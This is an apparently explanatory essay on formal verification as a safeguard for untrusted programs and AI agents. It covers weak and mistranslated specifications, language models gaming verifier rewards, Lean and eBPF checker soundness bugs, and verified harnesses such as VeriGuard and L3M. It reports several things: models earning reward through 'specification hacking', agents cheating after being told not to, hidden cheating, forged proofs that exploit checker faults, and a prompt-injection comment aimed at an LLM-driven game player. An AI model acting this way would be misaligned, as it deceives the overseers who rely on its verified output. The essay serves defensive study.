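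A weaker bound holds for the game with errors. If errors have turned $k$ of Tit for Tat's defections into cooperation, the opponent's lead is at most $5 + 5k$. The argument that numbers the moves 0 and 5 still works, except that each of these errors leaves one difference of 5 that doesn't cancel. The proof already covers any moves the opponent might make, including those changed by errors.

"Never defects first" holds up less well, because no program can guarantee it if its own moves can go wrong. With a 1% error rate, Tit for Tat would defect first against a steady cooperator in about 87% of 200-round matches. The host can fix this by applying the requirement to the moves a program chooses rather than the moves that get played. Both Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger pass that version, but neither may play as the host hoped. If both players submit Grim Trigger and each has a 1% error rate, the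 first error comes in round 50 on average, and both programs soon choose defection for the rest of the match. Two copies of Tit for Tat recover from some errors and make others worse. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

### Weak, vacuous and mistranslated specifications

Computer scientists have names for some of these failures. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define them for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has a precondition, which says what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which says what must be true of its output. For a valid input $x$, let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. A specification is

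- *strong* if valid inputs exist and $A(x)$ has exactly one member for each of them;
- *weak* if $A(x)$ has more than one member for some valid input;
- *vacuous* if there are no valid inputs;
- *infeasible* if $A(x)$ is empty for some valid input.

One example of a weak specification is for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

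A host may be happy with a weak specification, such as "never defects first", which allows either move once the opponent has defected. A strong specification can also be wrong. Only Tit for Tat meets the three requirements above, but a host whose game has errors might prefer a more forgiving program.

Every program meets a vacuous specification. For example, a host might require that a program cooperate whenever the opponent has already cooperated in the current round. This never happens because both players move at the same time, so a program that always defects passes. To catch such cases, Silva and colleagues have Dafny try to prove a contradiction from the specification's assumptions. A proof shows that no input can satisfy those assumptions, but the specification may still be vacuous if Dafny finds none, because the prover can miss a contradiction.

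No program can meet an infeasible specification, so the host at least finds out that something is wrong. For example, "never trails by more than 4 points" and "never defects first" cannot both hold, because a program that cooperates in round 1 may fall 5 points behind.

A mistranslated specification is precise, but it means something different from the sentence it was supposed to express. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example involving the least number with a certain property. In Lean, the function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean can therefore accept a translation that uses `sInf` even when the number it is supposed to describe doesn't exist.

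The same mistake could let an unforgiving program past a host who wants forgiving ones. Suppose the host requires a program to cooperate again within ten rounds of its first defection, and defines the waiting time as the `sInf` of all the delays after which it cooperates. Grim Trigger never cooperates again, so the set is empty, the waiting time is 0, and the program passes.

### How often language models write bad specifications

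Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is turning what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. Only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. For instance, "remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or removing both.

Experts can also misjudge specifications that are already formal. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that are in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

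Silva and colleagues checked such labels on a larger scale. Their tool makes small changes to a program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and looks for an input on which one of them gives a different output from the original. The altered program and the input together prove that the specification is weak. They ran the tool on 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two collections and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. That total is poor evidence of how often models make mistakes, because the builders of the larger collection had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification for each problem. The errors in the labels are more informative. In that collection's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the smaller collection, which people had labelled, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those were weak specifications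 labelled strong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, looked at a harder case, in which the program may be wrong. They gave three language models a description of a programming task and a C program written for it, and asked for a specification that would test the program against the description. The models weren't told whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 500 were correct and 903 were not.

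| Model | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Passed because the specification followed the faulty code | Passed because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 36 | 33 |

If half of all submitted programs were correct, a program that passed GPT-5.5's specification would be correct about 87% of the time, compared with about 61% for GPT-5.4-mini's. Most correct programs also failed, so failing was only weak evidence that a program was incorrect. The researchers' automatic test rated the specification as faithful to the task for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs.

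The table also shows that models copied a program's error into the specification more often than they wrote a specification that was merely too loose. One correct program shows how copying can make a proof easier. The task defines a sequence of shapes step by step and asks how many cells the $n$th has, and the program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step specification when it had both the task and the code, and the verifier couldn't prove it. When it had only the code, it repeated the formula as the specification, and the proof went through at once, as it would have even if the formula had been wrong.

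Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use. They also sorted the specifications by running tests, and this sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement.

Other studies differ on how well models do. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models mostly struggled to write specifications that compiled and contained enough information for the verifier to check the program, though few contradicted themselves. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs, needing two attempts on average.

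That second study relied on tests to catch weak specifications. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's specification, not its code. A test such as "after the opponent plays C, D, C, the program cooperates" therefore fails if the specification is too weak to imply it, even if the program would cooperate. This test would have shown that the host's first two requirements allow Grim Trigger.

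Tests can also help users work out what they want. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A similar system could ask the host whether a program should still be defecting in round 50 because of one defection in round 3.

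### Models that learn to exploit weak specifications

Researchers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a verifier accepts their code. A model can then earn reward by exploiting any weakness in the specification, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls "specification hacking". Some of the paper's training tasks had postconditions so loose that a program returning a constant would pass, and others came with helper functions that already computed the answer. Although the verifier worked correctly throughout, the model's programs quickly became short and repetitive, often just returning a constant or calling a helper.

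Benchmarks contain similar gaps. One specification in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) is for convolution, a standard signal-processing operation that combines two lists of numbers. It fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it.

A model that also writes the specification can make its own task easier. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a training method that gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`, which any output satisfies, or `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Without that rule, an empty specification that passes could earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

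Trivial specifications may be rare in practice. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small trained model and classed 4 as trivial specifications and 60 as weak ones, which looked reasonable but left out part of the intended behaviour. The weak ones are harder to catch because banning a few phrases won't remove them.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a different safeguard, in which researchers fix the specification in advance so that the model can't change it, then audit the code the model submits. If the audit and the verifier disagree, the audit overrides the verifier. The researchers audit the code rather than the model's reasoning because of earlier evidence that models can learn to hide this kind of cheating. Telling a model not to cheat isn't enough. According to The Next Web, DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 mathematical conjectures written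 in Lean, and 14% cheated after being told not to.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A widely publicised proof shows a related gap, between a formal proof and the written argument that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed to solve a famous open problem about the equations of fluid motion by showing that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the solution to the equations breaks down. OpenAI published both a paper and a formalization in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the formalization took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

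In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper concerns a differential equation with a source term $F$ and a solution written $N^{-1}F$. It limits the size of the solution's first $m$ derivatives using the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

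Here $\|\cdot\|_{C^m}$ is the largest absolute value taken by a function or any of its derivatives up to order $m$. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of $F$. This is because the paper's proof sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the terms in the Lean proof shrink like the inverse fourth power. In a second example, about the pressure in the fluid, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the method of proof.

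Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but point out that it doesn't certify the paper's own lemmas and arguments. They don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

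In a simpler experiment, Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to translate a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ for $x \ge -1$ into Lean. The proof they supplied relied on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The chatbot returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its output is not penalised for changing the argument it was given.

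This kind of mismatch is fairly harmless to a host as long as the formal theorem is the one it needs. It becomes a problem if the host relies on a claim in the submitter's written explanation that the theorem doesn't cover. Errors in the theorem statements themselves are worse. Bastounis and colleagues describe Meta's announcement that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. One Lean user examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

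Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI, even one that could solve the halting problem, can always tell whether a mathematical text can be faithfully translated. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to methods that must work for every input. People can still compare a particular specification with what they meant, which is much easier when the specification is short.

### Specifying harm

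The most ambitious proposals would extend proofs from programs to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the model. A separate paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposes requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans.

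In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that the first proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Against the second proposal, he argues that nobody knows enough biology to predict what an arbitrary piece of DNA will do in a human body. He also considers neural networks with billions of parameters far too large for current verification tools. He isn't against formal verification itself and supports using AI to write verified software.

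Defenders of these proposals answer that the useful guarantees are narrower. A host could require that a synthesis machine never make any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. This is a safety property of the machine's control software and can be proved without a model of the human body. The proof still depends on the list and on the assumption that the hardware makes the sequence the software specifies, much as the Tit for Tat bound depended on the game carrying out the chosen move.

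The critics seem right about "harmless" and the defenders right about "not on this list". They still disagree about how much protection a list gives. A new pathogen won't be on it, and someone could order harmless-looking fragments and join them later. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept like "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

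Social harms are even harder to specify, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and what they do with it. Rules about messages and promises, like those for programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can't cover that.

### Who writes the specification

When the submitter and the host want different things, it matters who writes the specification. A submitter who plans to exploit the host would choose a specification that sounds reassuring and that its program meets. For example, the submitter of the 20-move trigger program could offer a valid proof that the program never defects first.

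In proof-carrying code, the host therefore sets the policy. The submitter must also not be able to change it afterwards. Silva and colleagues' validator enforces this, much as Lean's comparator does, by rejecting any file that has changed outside the regions marked for the proof.

But the host can't demand any guarantee it likes, because submitters may refuse. In a program game each player is in effect the host for the other's program, and would like a guarantee that the other always cooperates. A player who gave that guarantee would risk getting 0 in every round. The three requirements from the beginning of this section are more balanced, because the bound of 5 points protects the player who submits the program and the other two protect the opponent. If both players accept all three, both programs must behave like Tit for Tat, and in a game without errors both players get 3 points a round.

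The two players can also test a draft specification by trying to write the worst program that meets it. If one player finds that Grim Trigger meets it, that player can show the other the program and a history in which the program behaves unacceptably. The other player doesn't have to trust the first, because anyone can check that the program meets the specification and run it on that history. They may still disagree about whether to exclude Grim Trigger, since a player who wants to deter every defection may prefer it to Tit for Tat.

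## When the checker or the machine beneath it is wrong

Even with exactly the right specification, a host still needs a checker that rejects false proofs, and a compiler, runtime and processor that run the accepted program as the proof describes. In 2026 people found faults in proof checkers, in compiled code and in a runtime, often with the help of language models.

### Honest authors and dishonest ones

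When an honest author makes a mistake in a proof, the checker usually reports an error. The mistake gets through only if it happens to trigger a fault in the checker, which is unlikely because the author isn't looking for one. A dishonest submitter can search for faults by running its own copy of the checker as often as it likes, then hand in only what the checker wrongly accepts. A host can tolerate a checker that is wrong about one proof in a trillion if its submitters are honest, but a dishonest submitter may search for that proof.

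If a checker accepts even one proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of anything, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Given an accepted proof that 0 = 1, a submitter can extend it to derive "this program never defects first", or any other specification the host might publish, for any program. DupocBot, which cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will, scores at least 1 against every opponent as long as its proofs are sound. If its checker is faulty, a program that always defects could supply a forged proof, and DupocBot would cooperate and score 0.

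Looking for such faults used to take a patient expert, but language models have made it much easier. In March 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in the proof assistant Rocq. Four months later, Lean was found to be faulty too.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has settled it in nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

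The conjecture is still open, because the disproof relied on a fault in Lean's kernel. According to the Lean team's account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. The team had a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

The fault was in how the kernel handled data types defined using other data types. For these, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary type and checks that. If none of the original type's fields used a parameter, the simplified version omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Lean's ordinary front end does check it, so the problem could arise only if a submitter wrote code that passed definitions directly to the kernel.

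Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, keeps the submitter's code away from the checking. But according to the Lean (2026) release notes for the fix, this fault could be exploited even against comparator. Keeping the submitter's code out doesn't help if the kernel that rechecks the proof has the fault.

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel fault on 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checks definitions and theorems for variables that refer to nothing, but it had skipped this check for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. This fault mattered less because, according to Lean's notes, only code running in the same process as the kernel could use it, and such code already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted. Hosts who used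 comparator were safe from it.

People found more bugs once they were looking. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes. The notes describe five as fixing soundness bugs or issues, including the two above, and a sixth as fixing a possible one. Two of those five problems affected users of comparator.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* opens with the Collatz story but adds that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants other than Lean, including Isabelle, which is older.

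A small kernel helps because people have less code to examine. But Lean's kernel still has to handle some intricate features, and three of the twelve changes in August concern the kind of type definition behind the Collatz disproof.

A host can also reduce what the checker has to handle by rejecting submissions that use features the host doesn't need. The Tit for Tat proof uses numbers, lists and a type with two moves. A host that accepted only proofs like this could reject any submission that defines one data type by way of another, and that rule would have blocked the Collatz disproof. The filter would have to check the definitions that reach the kernel, because a submitter's code can create definitions that don't appear in the source text.

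### Thirteen bugs in five thousand lines

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which adds solver-made proofs to Linux's own analysis of eBPF programs, relies on a checker of about 5,000 lines. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker, or roughly one for every 400 lines.

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left unchecked | 1 | The checker accepts whatever equation the proof states |
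| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule about products ignores overflow |
| Missing checks | 4 | Rules for true-or-false statements also accept numbers |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker writes past the end of an array |

In the proofs for 361 program files from BCF's evaluation, the checker accepted 7.2% of the steps without checking them. The 33-step proof for the two records in an 800-byte buffer contains one such step. Testing the checker on real proofs wouldn't reveal this, because a solver that works correctly produces true equations whether or not the checker checks them.

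One of the unsound rules looks reasonable because it holds for ordinary whole numbers. Multiplying both sides of a comparison by a positive number preserves the order, so $64 > 0$ gives $64 \times 2 > 0 \times 2$. But a computer that stores each number in 8 bits can represent only −128 to 127, so $64 \times 2$ wraps around to −128, which is less than 0. The rule should have required the products to fit in the available bits. Cai and colleagues found the bug when they tried and failed to prove the rule correct. They then forged a proof to see whether the bug mattered in practice, and a Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted it.

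They fixed this by replacing the checker with Keel, a verified checker that reads the same proofs. They wrote a version in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe condition is impossible. Since the Linux kernel can't run Lean programs, they also wrote a version in a small subset of C, and proved that this version accepts no proof the Lean version would reject, never performs an undefined operation, and frees all the memory it allocates.

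Another theorem bounds Keel's running time and memory by an amount proportional to the size of its input. Without such a bound, a submitter who can't fool the checker might still hang the machine by giving the checker an endless job. Keel starts with a fixed budget, deducts from it before every operation whose resource use depends on the input, and rejects the proof if the budget runs out. The time bound is in abstract steps, though, so it doesn't guarantee an answer within a certain number of milliseconds.

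Connecting the C version to the Lean one took 52,398 lines of proof, and the limits on time and memory took another 12,863. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write them. Adding a rule later takes far fewer lines, with a median of 35 for each of 13 new rules, because every rule has a separate proof. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces. In a test on 1,588 real program files, Linux accepted and rejected the same files with either checker, and Keel rejected the forged proofs.

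Keel still has a trusted base. It includes the C compiler, the 268-line program that prints the verified checker as C, and the descriptions of C, of fixed-size arithmetic and of the kernel functions that Keel calls. It also includes the part of Linux that writes down the condition to refute. If that part writes the wrong condition, Keel will correctly check a proof about the wrong condition.

The proofs about Keel also depend on Lean's kernel, but the risk seems much smaller here, even after the summer's events. Lean has to check one set of proofs, whose authors want them to be right and which anyone can recheck with a newer kernel, whereas Keel has to check a stranger's proof every time BCF requires one.

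Verifying the checker can't remove the need for trust altogether. Lean can verify Keel because Keel's proofs use a much weaker logic than Lean's. But if Lean is consistent, it can't prove that everything its kernel accepts is true, because that would also prove Lean's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The proof is possible with an added assumption, but anyone relying on it then has to trust that assumption.

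### Faults around the eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF verifier is one part of a larger system. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,766 faults from 2016 to 2025 and sorts them by the component that caused them.

| Component | What it does | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs accepted programs and gives them access to the rest of the kernel | 1,851 | 67% |
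| Verifier | Decides which programs to accept | 520 | 19% |
| JIT compiler | Turns accepted programs into machine instructions | 222 | 8% |
| User-space tools | Prepare and load programs | 172 | 6% |

(The rows add up to 2,765, one fewer than the study's total.)

So a perfect verifier would have prevented fewer than one in five of these. The researchers examined a sample of 642 faults more closely and found 420 in the runtime. Of those, 135 were timing errors between parts of the system running at once, caused for example by a missing lock. In another 100, an eBPF program could reach a flaw in some other part of the kernel. A proof about the submitted program won't reveal either kind unless its model of the kernel includes them.

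Faults in the verifier are rarer but undermine the guarantee more directly. Linux 5.8 added a kind of pointer that might be null. The verifier was supposed to stop programs from doing arithmetic on such pointers until they had checked that the pointers weren't null, but it relied on a list of the kinds this applied to, and nobody had added the new one. The verifier could then conclude that a value was 0 when it was 1, and an attacker could use the difference to read and write arbitrary memory.

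The totals are a poor measure of how many ways there are to attack Linux, because about 88% of the faults come from records of kernel developers' repairs and only 197 from the public database of vulnerabilities. The shares also depend on where people look. The researchers ran Syzkaller, the standard tool for testing Linux with random inputs, for 72 hours, and its discoveries were concentrated in a small group of runtime faults. Other components may have more faults than anyone has found.

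### Compiled code and the runtime

Lean's kernel can settle some statements by calculating the answer itself, which is slow. The command `native_decide` has Lean compile the calculation, run it as machine code and accept the result without checking it. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a function for extracting part of a text had two conflicting behaviours. For certain extreme inputs, its logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's genuine formalization.

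A careful host would have caught the false proof by running `#print axioms`, which shows an extra unproved assumption whenever a proof relies on `native_decide`. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The Lean team merged a fix for the dangerous part, an error in how the compiled code used memory, about three hours after the report, but took five days to remove the disagreement itself.

A disagreement like this is harder to spot when a host runs the program instead of only checking a theorem. Suppose a submitter proves in Lean, without `native_decide`, that its program never defects first, and the program uses the faulty function to read the opponent's moves. The proof covers the function's definition, but the host runs the compiled version, which may return a different result. `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual.

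*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes Gopinathan's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz fault, set a Claude agent to attack the code, after deleting the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code 105.8 million times on altered and malformed inputs.

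It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for software of this type. But it did find two faults elsewhere:

- **A part nobody had verified.** The module that opens archive files believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents and tried to reserve that much memory. A tiny file claiming an enormous size would crash the program. There were no theorems about this module.
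- **The Lean runtime.** When a program asked for an enormous amount of memory, the runtime's calculation of how much to reserve could overflow and give a tiny number. The program would then write past the end of what it had received. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

The theorem about compression couldn't have ruled out either of these faults. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and attackers write their own files. On its own, the theorem doesn't require any compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The runtime fault is more troubling because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so a better specification for lean-zip wouldn't have helped.

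Theorems about what a program returns also don't cover what it reveals through its running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret password of eight lowercase letters and stops at the first wrong letter. A slower program always compares all eight. Both give the same answer for every guess, and in Lean's logic functions that always return the same values are equal, so no theorem can hold for one function and fail for the other. But someone who can measure the faster program's running time can work out the password letter by letter, in at most $8 \times 26 = 208$ guesses instead of up to $26^8$, about 209 billion. Ruling this out requires a semantics that records time and a proof that compares runs with different secrets. Keel's semantics counts steps, but its theorem only limits the total, and a program can stay under the limit and still leak the secret. Real running time also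 depends on details of the processor that the count leaves out.

### How much a second checker helps

A host can make forgery harder by requiring several checkers to accept a proof. Lean's slides from June 2026 list four kernels (one written in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself) and include an invitation to build more. After the July fault, Lean's developers promised to invest in further independent checkers.

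Suppose a determined submitter has a 10% chance of finding a forged proof that gets past any given checker. If the checkers' faults are independent, the chance of getting past all $n$ of them is at most $0.1^n$, because a single proof has to get past every checker and tricks that work separately may not combine.

The figures change if the checkers have something in common, such as copied code or the same misreading of Lean's rules. Say there is a 2% chance that they all share a fault the submitter can find, and that their other faults are independent. If each checker on its own still fails 10% of the time, the chance that all $n$ fail is

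$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0816^n.$$

| Checkers | All fail, if faults are independent | All fail, with a 2% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

With a shared fault in the picture, a second checker is well worth having, but a third adds little and no number of checkers gets the risk below 2%. (The 10% and the 2% are made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real numbers.)

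The Collatz disproof partly supports using more than one checker. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, and accepted it only because nanoda was missing a different check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and its developers had fixed it a week before the Lean fault came to light. A host running both checkers, with nanoda up to date, would have rejected the disproof.

Faults in different checkers may not be independent, for several reasons. The kernel written in Lean, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it ports the official code for handling the types involved. VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, reports that the official kernel also lacked a check much like the one missing from nanoda, so these two checkers may have had more in common than the Lean team's account suggests.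 Some of the other checkers are also closely related. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that began as a copy of nanoda and skips some comparisons to save time.

The timing is also suspicious, because faults in two checkers came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that models had recently become good enough to find faults of this kind. If he is right, a new model makes every checker easier to fool at the same time. Suppose the chance of fooling a checker is 1% with older models and 19% with newer ones, and the host thinks the submitter is equally likely to have either. The average chance of fooling one checker is 10%, but the chance of fooling two otherwise independent checkers is $(0.01^2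 + 0.19^2)/2$, or 1.8%, rather than the 1% you would get by squaring the average.

Shared tests can catch known faults. Lean Kernel Arena now has a test for the July fault, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, and the current versions of the official kernel and nanoda both reject the test's proof. Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs it was tested on, but it also failed to accept 2 of 102 valid ones. A host who requires every checker to agree will turn away an honest submitter whenever any checker fails to accept a valid proof.

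For simple programs, a host can run a second check that is almost entirely independent of the proof assistant. If the submitted program is a finite-state strategy, a few lines of code can trace its states against an opponent that always cooperates and check whether it ever defects first. A submitter who forged a Lean proof of that property would also have to get past this check, and a fault in how Lean handles data types wouldn't help them do that.

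## What a proof about one program leaves open

A host can have the right specification, a valid proof and a faultless checker, and still not know what will happen in the match. The program may leave its decision to a language model, which the proof doesn't cover. The submitter may run a different program from the one the host checked. Even if the program behaves exactly as proved, the outcome still depends on what the other programs do.

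### A program that asks a language model

This program lets a language model choose its move:

```python
def move(opponent_source, history):
    prompt = (
        "You are playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.\n"
        f"Your opponent's program: {opponent_source}\n"
        f"The moves so far: {history}\n"
        "Answer with one letter, C or D.")
    answer = ask_model(prompt)
    if answer == "C":
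        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Anyone can read these ten lines, but they don't determine the move. A proof about them has to treat `ask_model` as a function that might return any text. Write $w(h, a)$ for the move the code makes after history $h$ if the model answers $a$. Without further knowledge of the model, a host can prove a requirement $\varphi$ on the program's moves only if it holds for every answer:

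$$\forall h\ \forall a:\ \varphi(h, w(h, a)).$$

After any history, the program cooperates if the model answers "C" and defects otherwise. The host can therefore prove that the program returns C or D once the model has answered, and that it defects if the model answers "Cooperate" instead of "C". The host can't prove that the program never defects first. Nor can it prove the 5-point bound on losses, because a model that always answers "C" falls further behind a defector in every round. DupocBot, which cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will, defects against this program even if the model always answers "C".

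Testing the model beforehand gives only limited reassurance, because its provider can update it without any change to the program. The prompt also includes the opponent's source code, so an opponent can add a comment telling the model to answer "C". An attack like this, which gets a model to follow instructions in text it should treat as data, is called prompt injection.

The host can recover some guarantees by putting verified code between the model and the game, such as the monitors for "never defects first" and the 5-point bound. With both monitors in place, the model chooses only in rounds where the opponent has defected before but isn't ahead, so in effect its only choice is whether to forgive. If the host also forbids defecting right after the opponent cooperated, the model has no choices left, because only Tit for Tat's behaviour meets all three requirements.

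### Verified code around an agent

Agents that send emails or edit files need wrappers too, and their rules are harder to write down. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns the rule into a Python function, called a policy, and writes preconditions and postconditions for it. The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. It runs automatically generated tests on the policy, and then a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the policy meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. While the agent runs, the finished policy checks each action before it takes effect.

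The policy takes structured inputs, such as a list of recipients, but the agent's plans are free text. A language model therefore fills in the inputs from each plan, and the proof doesn't cover that step. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, a plan gives one recipient's address and only the name of another, yet the expected list has an address for both. If the model fills in the second address incorrectly, the policy will approve a list containing the wrong address, even though the policy itself works as proved.

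Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of attacks such as injected instructions and poisoned memory. They compared it with a simpler defence in which a language model judges directly whether an action breaks the rules.

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, either defence | Tasks completed, model as judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
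| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard and the unverified judge both stopped every attack, though VeriGuard let the agents finish more of their work. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53.5% to 0% before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the proof stopped any attacks. A proof could still help against attacks that aren't in the benchmark, provided the model fills in the inputs correctly. In a separate test of whether agents refuse forbidden web actions, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of them, so a few got past a policy that had been through the whole process.

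The response to a detected violation also matters. When VeriGuard only reported the broken rule to the agent and prompted it for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call as well reduced that to about zero.

### Assuming that the model is already hijacked

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker controls the model completely and ask what the model can then do. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions, and it is written in Lean. Each agent has a grant that lists its permissions, such as which folders it may change and which sites it may contact. The harness creates a token for each permission. Every function that touches files, the network or other programs takes the matching token as an argument, so a tool without the token can't express the call. Even if injected text makes the model try to send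 data to a stranger's website, it can't give the model a token for that site.

Agents can also write their own tools as Lean programs. The type of such a program lists the permissions it needs, and the harness offers the tool to the agent only if the agent already has those permissions.

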